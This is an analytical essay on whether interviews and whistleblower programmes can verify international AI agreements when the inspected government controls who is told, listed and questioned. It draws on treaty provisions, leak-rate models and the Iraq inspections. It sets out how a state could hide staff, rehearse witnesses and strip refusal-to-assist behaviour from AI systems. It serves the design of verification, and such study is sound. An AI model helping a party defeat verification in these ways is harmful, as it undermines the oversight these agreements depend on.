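# Interviews and whistleblowers as verification when the inspected party controls access to witnesses

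## What interviews and whistleblowers are supposed to verify

Verification means checking whether a state or company is following a rule it has accepted. In arms control, much of this work concerns objects, as when inspectors count missiles, seal containers of nuclear material and take samples. Some violations leave little for an outsider to measure, but the people who carried them out know about them. Treaties and audits therefore also rely on testimony, which inspectors get by questioning staff or encouraging them to come forward.

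Suppose two governments agree not to train any AI model above a certain size. Inspectors from one side visit a laboratory on the other, with a treaty right to question its staff, and the host government gives them a list of forty names. All forty people answer the questions, their accounts agree, and none of them has heard of a forbidden training run. The inspectors will hear the same answers whether the laboratory is keeping the agreement or the government has moved the forbidden work to another building, with staff who are not on the list.

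The government in this example is the inspected party, the state or company whose compliance is in question (papers on AI often call it the "Prover"). The verifier checks compliance and can be another state, an international agency or an auditor. In arms control it has mostly been another state. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements and found that the parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral ones. About half of the multilateral mechanisms work that way, and the rest use a body set up by the treaty or an outside organisation. Talking to a verifier can therefore be a lot to ask of an employee, who may be speaking to officials of a rival government.

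Personnel-based verification checks compliance through what people know and disclose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes intelligence work, interviews and whistleblower programmes in this category, and distinguishes the last two by whether the person intends to reveal a violation. In an interview, the verifier questions staff, who may reveal a violation against their will because two accounts of the same month do not match or because a supposed engineer cannot describe the work. A whistleblower programme is a standing channel for people who report violations on purpose, and it protects and sometimes pays them. Interviews fail when staff lie well, and whistleblower programmes fail when staff are too loyal or frightened to report. Both methods need a knowing insider, someone with information that would reveal the violation.

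In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) class whistleblowing among the methods that a state can use without the other side's consent, and interviews among those that need it. But they also point out that a determined government could physically or digitally block its employees from contacting the verifier, and they suggest regular in-person meetings as a remedy. Those meetings need the inspected party's permission, so a whistleblower programme that depends on them needs consent too.

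### The case for asking people

Proponents start with the number of people who work on an AI model. Baker and colleagues counted the names in AI developers' published contributor lists and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Of these, 85, 222 and 712 respectively were "core" contributors. The developers defined these categories differently, and the lists probably leave out many other people who could notice something, such as the crews who build and maintain data centres.

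A government that broke an agreement on this scale would need researchers and engineers, officials to give the order, and staff to run the computing cluster. A secret cluster would also need builders, chip and electricity suppliers, and procurement staff. The more people are involved, the more likely it is that one will talk. Spreading the work over many small sites would make it harder to find by satellite or site inspection, but would probably involve more people.

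Testimony can also answer questions that instruments cannot. A power meter can show how heavily a data centre was used in March, but not whether anyone listened to the safety team. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) cite this as an advantage of both interviews and whistleblowers, because people can speak to loosely worded safety commitments, while many technical checks can confirm only narrow claims about a model.

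Interviews are also cheaper and faster to set up than some forms of technical monitoring. Some monitoring would require fitting a sensor or network tap to nearly every AI chip in a data centre, which Baker and colleagues think could mean making and installing millions of devices. Other forms need new chips. Interviews need a room, trained questioners and an agreement about what they may ask. If governments wanted a treaty within months, testimony would be one of the few verification methods they could have ready.

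Probably the best argument for testimony is that it can protect the technical monitoring, because anyone who defeats the sensors becomes another insider who knows about the cheating. To get round a check built into a chip, a state might use people to find or plant a flaw in the hardware, tamper with machines on site, or swap a compromised design into the production line. A specialist in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would by default learn of a change to an existing chip design, because it passes through software-enforced approvals, physical tests and several layers of sign-off. Few people are able to attack such hardware in the first place. One academic the team interviewed put the number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, and another estimated at least 200 in Europe, so a verifier might be able to offer most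 of them a chance to report. On this argument, testimony doesn't have to verify an agreement alone, but only to make defeating the technical monitoring riskier.

Automation weakens all of this. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The contributor lists above describe models from 2023 and 2024, so they may overstate how many people a developer would have to trust on a comparable project today. Managers, data centre crews and human overseers might still be needed. Baker and colleagues also suggest that AI engineers could be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that behaviour, but whoever removed it would then know about the violation.

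### How proponents rate the methods

Baker and colleagues set out six "layers" of verification, each of which, if fully built, is meant to give its own assurance that a state is complying. The layers are security features inside AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They are grouped by kind, not ranked by merit. The authors describe whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple and as having precedents, and they call whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready".

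Baker and colleagues list "unclear effectiveness" as a drawback of both whistleblower programmes and interviews. The effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, while that of interviews depends on how well the accomplices can lie. The inspected party can influence all of these factors, and the verifier can hardly observe them. A government can keep the group small, vet and monitor its members, and rehearse their answers. More reliable lie detection would help the interviewer, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it, because governments could easily abuse it.

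Their paper gives two different impressions of how much this matters. Drawing on published work, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, they say they could outline a plausible answer to every way of cheating they identified. But in their appendix on whistleblowers, they concede that a state might achieve enough secrecy and loyalty for all the accomplices to lie, and that it is unclear whether rewards and protection would overcome a major effort of that kind. The concession in the appendix seems more important for a powerful state with a lot to gain.

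Scher and Thiergart seem more favourable to whistleblower programmes and interviews, giving them their top feasibility rating, "High", and less than a year to put in place. Most of the mechanisms they review would take years of research. For example, a secure add-on that monitors AI chips gets "Medium" and two to five years.

The rating measures readiness. "High" means that the authors know of no major technological hurdle, and the time is their estimate of how long design and introduction would take. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates. The rating has little to do with reliability. In the same tables, test results that a developer reports about its own models, with no outside check, also get "High" and less than a year,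 though the authors say such results provide "very little confidence" on their own.

They say separately that whistleblowers and interviews are "likely to be effective", citing strong precedent and the wide range of claims that people can speak to. But they have in mind interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety, and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance and are backed by asylum. An inspected government would have to grant or tolerate most of these conditions, and they presuppose that it would when they assume strong political will.

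Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider the same two methods and are much more pessimistic. They think the methods' value depends almost entirely on the stakes. When the stakes are low, they think a right to interview people across an organisation could give the verifier fairly high certainty, since nobody would go to extraordinary lengths to deceive it. They see severe limits in a high-stakes agreement, where a secret violation could bring enough gain to justify great effort at concealment, and missing it would have very serious consequences. The inspected party then has both a motive to control what the verifier hears and the means to do so.

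### Where the inspected party controls access

In the laboratory example, the government's control operates at five points, beginning before the list of forty names and continuing after the inspectors go home.

1. Who is told. A government can divide a project so that each person knows only the part they need, a practice called compartmentalisation. The technician who keeps the cooling system running may have no idea what the chips are computing. Wasil and colleagues name secrecy and a small organisation as the obvious ways to evade whistleblowers.

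2. Who is listed. Interviewers draw their witnesses from a roster, a list of staff, and normally the inspected party writes it. It can leave people out or put impostors in, a problem that Baker and colleagues acknowledge. It can also do the work in an organisation that it never registered as an AI developer, so that an accurate roster of the registered laboratory contains nobody who knows anything.

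3. Who is produced. Even a person on the roster has to appear. The engineer whom the inspectors most want to see may be ill, abroad or newly transferred, and a helpful colleague may be available instead.

4. Who sits in the room. A minder is an official of the inspected party who attends an interview or accompanies the inspectors. He need not say anything. The witness knows that he is listening and whom he works for.

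5. What happens afterwards. Harack and colleagues note that a state can threaten potential whistleblowers, or people they love, in private. It can let staff believe that it would find out who had talked, or that it would punish everyone who might have.

The first three points make up witness selection, which is the inspected party's power to decide who works on a violation, who appears as staff and who may be interviewed. The other two concern pressure on the people the verifier manages to meet.

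An honest government has trouble proving that it is not using these powers. Even if it opens its personnel files and describes its hiring rules in detail, it could still be applying loyalty tests and threats that appear in no file. Harack and colleagues think that verifying the absence of such measures is probably intractable. They add that a state has legitimate reasons to restrict interviews, since an employee who talks freely about compliance may also reveal military or commercial secrets. It is therefore hard to tell whether a state that refuses interviews is hiding a violation or protecting those secrets.

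### What existing treaties grant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons, explicitly grants a right to interview. The right is in paragraph 46 of Part II of the Verification Annex, which the US government publishes on its US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. According to the site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annexes bind states as fully as the articles do.

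Paragraph 46 gives inspectors "the right to interview any facility personnel" for "the purpose of establishing relevant facts". The same provision requires interviews to take place "in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party". On paper, inspectors choose whom to question, and the state does not nominate witnesses. But the right covers the facility's personnel, and the state decides who works there.

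Other provisions let the inspected state learn more of what its employees say. It may object to a question as irrelevant, and if the head of the inspection team insists, the question goes in writing to the state, which answers it. The state's representatives may observe all verification activities, and on request it receives copies of the information gathered about its facilities, which seems to include interview notes. The state must also provide or arrange interpretation for the interviews, so inspectors may hear a chemist's answers through an interpreter found by the chemist's own government.

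Inspectors may record any refusal to permit an interview or allow an answer, along with the explanation, in the part of their report that deals with cooperation. If cooperation falls short, the head of the Convention's inspectorate must ask the state for clarification, and unresolved uncertainties go to the treaty's Executive Council. This procedure stops short of an adverse inference, which would treat the refusal of access as evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could allow that inference or define the refusal itself as a violation. Either rule would give a state a reason to produce its witnesses, but neither would apply to a state that refuses nothing and produces only witnesses who do not know the answers.

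The annex lets inspectors interview a wider range of people once someone alleges that chemical weapons have been used. Its Part XI, in Acts Online's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, gives them the right to interview people who may have been affected, eyewitnesses, and the medical staff who treated victims. Many of these people will never have been on any roster. This helps inspectors investigate an attack, but a secret production line or training run may have no victims or bystanders to interview.

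Nuclear safeguards rest instead on rights to documents, places and material. Under agreements with individual states, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which the IAEA describes as a way to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities through wider access to "information and sites". The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress, lists the measures involved: declarations about research, mines, waste and exports, inspections at short notice, access to declared fuel-cycle locations, and environmental samples. These measures do not give inspectors a right to question a named person, either alone or with others present.

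Harack and colleagues say that the IAEA can interview declared nuclear personnel during safeguards inspections, but the document they cite is a safety standard about the work of regulatory bodies, not a safeguards agreement. An IAEA guide for states (2014) is a better source, though a general one. It says that every type of safeguards agreement explicitly requires the state to cooperate. An inspector who wants to speak to an engineer can appeal to that duty, but it doesn't specify which engineer, where, or who else may listen. The UN Security Council tried to settle these questions for Iraq in 2002 with Resolution 1441, which gave inspectors the right to interview people in private and in a place of the inspectors' choosing.

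## Why choosing the witnesses defeats the test

A right to question people in private, like the one Resolution 1441 gave inspectors in Iraq, is only as useful as what those people know and are willing to say. The inspected party can influence both, and the worked examples use simple arithmetic to show how much that matters. Their numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often engineers on a forbidden project talk.

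### How many people know

Suppose n knowing insiders take part in a violation, and each has a probability p of disclosing it before the work is finished, on purpose or by a slip. If they act independently, the chance that the verifier hears from at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 300 ordinary employees who each have a 1% chance of disclosing, this chance is 95%. This reasoning underlies the common remark that a big secret can't last because someone would have talked.

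A government that picks its own staff can reduce both the number of people who could disclose and the chance that each one does. It might give the work to 20 people instead of 300, and vet them, watch them and pay them well to cut each one's chance of disclosing from 1% to 0.1%. The verifier's chance of detection then falls to 2%. It would be 18% with 20 ordinary employees, and 26% if all 300 were treated this way. The two measures compound because detection depends roughly on n × p, the expected number of disclosures, which drops from 3 to 0.02.

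Baker and colleagues' counts of listed contributors give a rough idea of how large n could have been for AI models of 2023 and 2024. The table applies the same two probabilities to these counts.

| Contributor list | People | Chance of at least one disclosure at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, core | 85 | 57% | 8% |
| GPT-4, all | 287 | 94% | 25% |
| Llama 3, core | 222 | 89% | 20% |
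| Llama 3, all | 529 | 99.5% | 41% |
| Gemini, core | 712 | 99.9% | 51% |
| Gemini, all | 1,254 | over 99.9% | 71% |

Even GPT-4's core contributors would give the verifier better than even odds if they were ordinary staff, but if staff were vetted, only the Gemini lists would. Automation may since have lowered these numbers. People on a contributor list also aren't necessarily knowing insiders, because compartmentalisation can keep much of a team from learning that the project breaks a rule.

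Assuming that witnesses act independently also overstates the chance of detection. Colleagues share an employer, a security service and often an opinion of whether the treaty is fair. Suppose there is an even chance that all 300 people stay loyal and silent, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance of disclosing. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance of detection drops from 95% to 50%, and adding more people hardly raises it. If the chance that the whole group stays loyal is 90%, and each member would otherwise have a 10% chance of disclosing, the average is again 1% but the chance of detection is only 10%. Detection can never be more likely than a failure of the group's loyalty, which vetting, appeals to patriotism and threats are meant to prevent. Correlation can occasionally help the verifier, because a purge or a change of government may make many people willing to talk at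 once, but it helps in time only if this happens before the inspected party has benefited from the violation.

### How fast secrets have leaked

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) makes the most explicit attempt to put a number on p. Grimes wanted to know whether thousands of people could have hidden a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. The model assumes a group of constant size N, each of whose members has a probability p of leaking in any given year. It treats 1 − (1 − p)^N as the group's yearly rate of failure, so the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

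Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis and left them untreated. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI.

| Secret | People counted as insiders | Years before exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
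|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes meant these rates as lower bounds. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and he used large values for the number of insiders and for how long the secret lasted. He concluded from the lowest rate that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable.

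For a verifier, though, his figures are discouraging. At the lowest rate, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure, and the whole Gemini list falls within that limit. At the FBI rate, which is about 60 times higher, the Gemini group would still have only a 23% chance of exposure in its first year, and a group of 20 would have about 0.5%. The 1% used above for ordinary staff is about twenty times what the FBI rate implies per person over a two-year project.

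Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) disputes nearly every step of Grimes's estimate. All three secrets came out, and nobody can count the secrets that didn't, so the sample may make people seem more talkative than they are. Grimes concedes that this could bias his leak rate, p, upwards but thinks his cautious choices elsewhere outweigh it. Hagen finds the most important of those choices, counting whole institutions as insiders, the least reasonable. For PRISM, Grimes counts the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, though he thinks far fewer knew about it. If 300 knew, his method would give about 409 leaks per million people per year, a hundred times his published rate.

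The dating of the Tuskegee study matters less to the arithmetic but seems the hardest part to defend. Grimes counts from 1947, arguing that the study became unethical once doctors had penicillin and withheld it. Hagen replies that the researchers had deceived the men since 1932, and that the question is how long people kept the secret. Counting all 40 years lowers the rate from 4.2 to about 2.6 per million.

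Sampling only exposed secrets probably makes p too high, counting every employee makes it too low, and either error could be large. A verifier therefore can't tell from Grimes's numbers whether an AI engineer would leak at the lowest estimated rate or at hundreds of times that rate. Grimes's later revisions to the mathematics don't help with this. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equation for groups that change in size and left the results for constant-size groups unchanged. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) restated the corrected model and still assumed that leaks are independent.

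Hagen reports an objection from another philosopher, Dentith, that seems more useful to a verifier than any of the leak rates. None of the people who exposed these three secrets had conspired to keep them. Frederic Whitehurst reported fraud in an FBI laboratory that he had taken no part in, and Peter Buxtun learned of the syphilis study through his job at the Public Health Service. Hagen answers that they were still insiders because they worked for the institutions involved. But nobody had chosen them to keep the secret. A government that controls access to a project can exclude people like them, and those who remain may leak at a much lower rate than in any of Grimes's cases.

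A leak also doesn't always expose anything. In 2006 an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Congress got involved, but in Hagen's account little changed until Snowden's disclosures seven years later. Hagen also cites David Coady's point that many conspiracies only need to stay secret temporarily. This is a particular problem for AI agreements because a training run may be over in months.

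### What a witness expects to happen next

Grimes treats p as a fixed property of the group. But an engineer deciding whether to report will consider what might happen to her afterwards, which depends partly on what the verifier does with her report. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this as a game between a principal who can intervene (in a treaty, the verifier), an agent who may be misbehaving (the inspected party), and a monitor who can report the agent (the engineer). Nobody can independently check the engineer's report, and the inspected party can credibly threaten to punish her if the verifier then intervenes.

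A verifier would naturally inspect whenever someone reports and at no other time, but each inspection would then reveal that someone had talked and, if few people knew, probably who. The government could threaten to punish the engineer only if an inspection occurs. That threat would frighten the engineer a great deal and seldom have to be carried out. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that a principal who responds too readily to information stops people from supplying it. The verifier therefore has to make inspections a less reliable sign of a report, by sometimes inspecting without one and sometimes not acting on one.

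Suppose the government will impose a loss of 10 units on the engineer whenever inspectors arrive. If they come after every report and never otherwise, reporting raises her expected loss by 10 units. If they come 60% of the time after a report and 40% of the time without one, reporting raises it by only 2 units, from 4 to 6. An engineer who values telling the truth at 3 units would report under the second policy but not the first. However, the second policy requires the verifier to make some pointless inspections and ignore some true warnings.

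Field evidence suggests that blurring can work. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested it at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh, where, according to VoxDev, they surveyed 2,245 workers about their direct supervisors. Under one design, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so that no supervisor could tell who had really complained. Compared with direct questions, this increased reports of physical harassment by 290% from 1.5%, sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%, and threatening behaviour by 45% from 9.9%.

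The random step has to be outside the worker's control. In a popular alternative, respondents privately toss a coin or use a similar device to determine whether they answer truthfully or give a set reply. Chassang and Zehnder show in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that, in theory, this is strategically equivalent to asking directly and protects nobody who fears retaliation, because respondents can ignore the coin and deny everything.

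A treaty would be much harder than a factory survey. If the punishment is 100 units instead of 10, as it might be for someone whose relatives the state can reach, reporting under the same blurred policy adds 20 units of expected punishment, and the engineer who valued the truth at 3 says nothing. The verifier could narrow the gap between 60% and 40% further, but its inspections would then depend less on what people told it. It may also have few inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. A verifier with three visits could hardly use one just to conceal an informant. The model also starts with a monitor who has seen something, but a party that selects its witnesses can often ensure that the people the verifier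 meets have nothing to report.

### Drawing from the wrong list

In an interview programme, the verifier also has to find the insiders who know about a violation before their answers can matter. Suppose that 20 of a laboratory's 1,000 staff know about one, and that inspectors interview 100 people chosen at random from a complete list. There is an 88% chance that they interview at least one of the 20. But if each insider interviewed has a 10% chance of giving something away, the chance of detecting the violation is only about 18%. Interviewing a third of the staff would raise it to about 50%, and interviewing all 1,000 would raise it to 88%.

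Rehearsal lowers these figures a great deal. If coaching reduces each insider's chance of a revealing mistake to 1%, inspectors catch the violation 2% of the time by interviewing the sample of 100 and 18% of the time by interviewing the entire laboratory. Better questions would then help them more than a larger sample.

If the government leaves the 20 knowing insiders off the roster, the inspectors have no chance of finding one, whether they interview 100 of the remaining 980 people or all of them. A random draw stops the inspected party from picking interviewees from a complete roster, but it doesn't stop that party from leaving people off the roster. Interviews drawn from an incomplete roster would look just as rigorous in the inspectors' report.

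Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem when they concentrated on the facilities that states declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that this original system for checking that states were not building nuclear weapons repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Others discovered the secret programmes, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. Baker knows of no major failure under the later system, in which inspectors can investigate suspect sites more readily and national intelligence agencies volunteer tips about where to look. The equivalent for interviews would be a source of witnesses' names that doesn't depend on the inspected party.

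Leaving people out carries some risk. The remaining 980 may notice that a well-known colleague has vanished from the staff list, and someone has to edit the list. Baker and colleagues argue that if a party sends an incomplete group, or one that includes impostors, members of the group could report the deception. Such reporting works best when a government hides people who already worked at the laboratory. If it recruited the 20 separately and housed them elsewhere, their absence from the list would surprise nobody.

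### What clean interviews should do to suspicion

Suppose the verifier starts with a 20% suspicion that the other party is cheating, and that an honest party would always pass the interviews. If a violator would pass them 40% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the suspicion that should remain after a clean round:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) = 9%

The interviews have more than halved the estimated probability of a violation. If a violator would pass 98% of the time, which corresponds to the 2% detection rate for 20 vetted insiders, the same calculation gives 19.7%. The inspectors have then questioned everyone on their list and learned almost nothing. The two cases differ in how well a violator could have prepared, and inspectors can't tell that from the transcripts.

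Repeated rounds of interviews would not be independent, because the government would use the same roster and the same rehearsed answers each time. If its preparations held in March, they would probably hold in June. Each clean round would therefore reduce suspicion by less than an independent one would, and even independent rounds would reduce it only slightly. It would take about 45 of them to bring suspicion from 20% down to 9%.

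Honest people also make mistakes, so a contradiction can be evidence of innocence. Suppose an honest laboratory has a 5% chance of producing a suspicious contradiction, because people misremember dates and disagree about who approved what, while a well-rehearsed violator has a 2% chance. A contradiction should then lower the estimated probability of a violation from 20% to 9%, because uncoached people are more likely to produce one. A faultless set of interviews should raise it very slightly. Few inspectors would report that smooth testimony had made them more suspicious, and they would need to know a good deal about rehearsal to justify it. But unless a verifier knows which kind of party produces more contradictions, it can't tell whether a contradiction should raise or lower its suspicion.

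### When concealment is worth paying for

To select witnesses, a government has to vet people, keep them apart from their colleagues, build or borrow a site, and accept slower work. Whether it will go to this trouble depends on the stakes, which is why Harack and colleagues distinguish low-stakes from high-stakes agreements.

Suppose a violation yields 2 units if undetected and −5 if detected, while complying yields zero. Selecting the witnesses lowers the violator's payoff by 5 units but cuts the chance of detection from 95% to 2%. Violating without concealment has an expected value of 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 5, or about −4.7. Violating and selecting the witnesses gives 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 5 − 5, or about −3.1. Both values are below zero, so the party does better to comply.

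Now suppose the gain is 100 and the penalty 200. Without concealment the expected value is 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 200 = −185, so a government that expected ordinary employees to be its witnesses would not cheat. With concealment it is 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 200 − 5 = 89. The interviews, the reporting channel and the effort needed to defeat them are the same in both agreements. The same programme could therefore work well for years in low-stakes audits and fail in the first agreement where a government badly wanted to cheat.

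The high-stakes result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The government can expect to gain from a violation as long as the chance of detection stays below about 32%, so it doesn't need to be confident that its people are 98% reliable. The secret project doesn't have to be efficient either. If 20 isolated people achieved only a tenth of what a full laboratory could, the gain would be 10, and the government would still do slightly better by violating.

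At a 2% chance of detection, complying becomes the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 4,650 units, more than 46 times the gain. It is hard to imagine one great power imposing such a penalty on another. Heavy penalties may also make testimony less informative. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) model a potential abuser and several potential victims. When the punishment is large compared with the benefit of the crime, the abuser has a reason not to abuse many people, so anyone who was abused should expect the others to have nothing to report. Yet each person is more willing to report when the others do too. They find that these pressures can make reports almost worthless as evidence and leave crime common, and one of the remedies they propose is a smaller punishment.

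*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) reaches a similar result for witnesses who risk retaliation. The result holds when a conviction brings severe punishment and the court combines the accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence. The parallel with treaties is loose, because each of these witnesses knows about a separate offence, whereas twenty engineers on a secret training run all know about the same violation. The parallel would be closer if a government divided its cheating among several small teams that knew nothing of each other, and the verifier waited for complaints from two teams before acting.

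### When the inspected party refuses

If interviews can mislead, perhaps the verifier should watch who declines them. According to a well-known argument in economics, silence reveals guilt. Imagine ten companies whose hidden breaches range from 0 to 9 in severity, and a regulator who assumes that any company refusing inspection has the average breach of those that refuse. If all ten refuse, the regulator assumes 4.5. The company with no breaches does better by accepting inspection, which raises the average among the rest to 5. The company with a breach of 1 then has a stronger reason to accept than before, and so on up the scale. In the end only the worst company has nothing to gain from accepting, so the regulator can infer that a company that refuses has a breach of 9. Economists call this unravelling, and it is the theoretical case for adverse inference.

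The argument assumes that opening up has no downside and that a company that opens up can prove what it claims. Neither assumption holds well in arms control. Daley summarises an explanation by two political scientists, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, for how seldom states agree to limit their weapons. Each side has to see enough to tell whether the other is keeping the deal, but the access that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst where a verifier can't see enough from outside and has to enter facilities where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. A compliant state may then refuse access to avoid exposing its military weaknesses.

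How bad this is depends on the technology. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missiles in fixed silos with biological weapons. The silos stand apart from civilian industry and are comparatively easy to observe. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI computing between the two. A large cluster of chips is visible, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. An inspector who checked its workload could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

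As a remedy, Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the answer about compliance can be technically separated from all other information, which he calls "filterability". He has machine records in mind, and filterability seems harder to achieve with people. An engineer probably can't explain convincingly why a training run stayed below the limit without describing how the laboratory works.

Refusing an interview is weaker evidence of a violation when honest parties also have secrets to protect. If honest parties never refused, any refusal would prove a violation. But suppose 30% of honest parties refuse in order to protect secrets, and 60% of violators refuse. With the same prior suspicion of 20%, a refusal raises it to 33%, which justifies a closer look but is well short of proof. This ambiguity was routine with the Soviet Union, which kept both permitted and forbidden work secret, and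 inspectors in Iraq had to judge refusals whose motives they could only guess.

When the inspected party chooses the witnesses, a refusal to allow interviews can become evidence of compliance. A violator that has hidden 20 engineers and rehearsed the remaining witnesses has little to fear from interviews and may welcome them. If only 10% of violators refuse, against 30% of honest parties, a refusal should lower the estimated probability of a violation from 20% to under 8%. Honest parties also have less reason to accept, because when violators pass 98% of the time, a clean round lowers that probability by only 0.3 percentage points. An honest government with a serious secret might reasonably decide that so small a benefit doesn't justify the risk of exposing it.

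Baker and colleagues note that verifiers in nuclear non-proliferation can already presume that a lack of cooperation indicates a substantive breach. They suggest instead making refusal itself a violation, which would avoid the guesswork. This rule would catch violators who were clumsy or had not had time to prepare. But honest states would lose secrets in every interview, so they would bargain in advance for narrow questions, limited lists of staff and officials in the room. Daley describes a similar loop for technical monitoring, in which states restrict access because they fear espionage, the restrictions leave doubt, and domestic critics use that doubt to demand more intrusive access.

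### What the calculations leave out

All these examples divide staff into those who know about a violation and those who don't. But Baker and colleagues point out that employees who are unaware of any violation may still know things that contradict what their employer has declared. A technician might remember that half the chips were unavailable in a month when the official log lists them as running a weather model. If the verifier can show staff the declarations that concern their own work, the number of useful witnesses could be much larger than the 20 people who know about the violation. The government could respond by lying only about things that no listed employee has seen, but that restricts what it can do.

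The examples also treat any disclosure as detection. A single engineer's accusation may change very little, as Klein's experience suggests, and people sometimes make false accusations. But even a vague remark can be valuable if the verifier can follow it up. Baker and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous finding could lead to a request for clarification and then to a focused investigation, with more random interviews and closer inspection at the suspect site. An interview can then be useful without proving anything, as long as it tells inspectors which building to visit and they have the right to go there.

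Governments also misjudge their own people. The payoff calculation assumes that the violator knows its chance of exposure, but a leader who has never tested the loyalty of these 20 engineers may fear a chance well above 32%, especially if another secret has just leaked. A whistleblower programme might then deter a violation it would have had little chance of catching. A government that is too sure of its people, however, may cheat and be caught.

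Finally, the formulas count a disclosure in the last week of a project as a success. Daley observes that a regime that finds a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning". Some people talk years later, after they have left their jobs, fallen out with their superiors or emigrated. That may be soon enough to catch a weapons plant that takes a decade to build, but probably not a training run that takes a few months.

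## Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq is the best-documented case of inspectors questioning people under a hostile government's control. Some of those people took more than a decade to give a full account. Iraqi scientists first admitted in 2004, a year after the government fell, that the country had destroyed bulk biological agent at a site it had never declared.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest until its inspectors left in December 1998. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, inspected Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003, two days before the American-led invasion.

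UNSCOM and UNMOVIC both had the right to go anywhere at any time, but they recruited differently. Governments lent UNSCOM nearly all its staff and paid their salaries. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review of both bodies' work, this created a strong perception that the United States influenced UNSCOM, and Iraq accused it of collecting intelligence for hostile purposes. An Iraqi engineer who spoke freely to UNSCOM could therefore appear to be helping an enemy. UNMOVIC hired most of its inspectors as UN employees and gave them several weeks of training, partly to avoid this suspicion.

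### What interviews found in the 1990s

Iraq's early declarations gave little detail and were often false. In the mid-1990s Iraq admitted to a programme of concealment, deception and denial, especially about biological weapons. It did not always produce the people inspectors asked to see. The inspectors gave notice of some interviews so that the right people would be there, which must have given the government time to prepare them.

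Interviews still helped to expose Iraq's work on VX, a nerve agent. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research. By 1996 it had declared the production of 3.9 tonnes of VX and 60 tonnes of key ingredients, and admitted that it had decided to hide parts of the programme. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* reports that interviews with scientists and technicians helped to find gaps in Iraq's account. Other sources filled those gaps. Purchase records revealed large imports of ingredients, which former suppliers helped to confirm. Defectors described how Iraq had put VX into weapons, and laboratories found traces of its breakdown products.

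Some of the gaps were hard to interpret. Iraq had made "Dibis", an intermediate product that could keep for months and that chemists could turn into VX in one step. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq could not give UNSCOM a technical explanation of why a batch from April 1990 was impure and spoiled within two days. Iraq might have given a poor answer to conceal a better product. But its chemical engineers often struggled to make pure agents in bulk, so they may not have known what went wrong.

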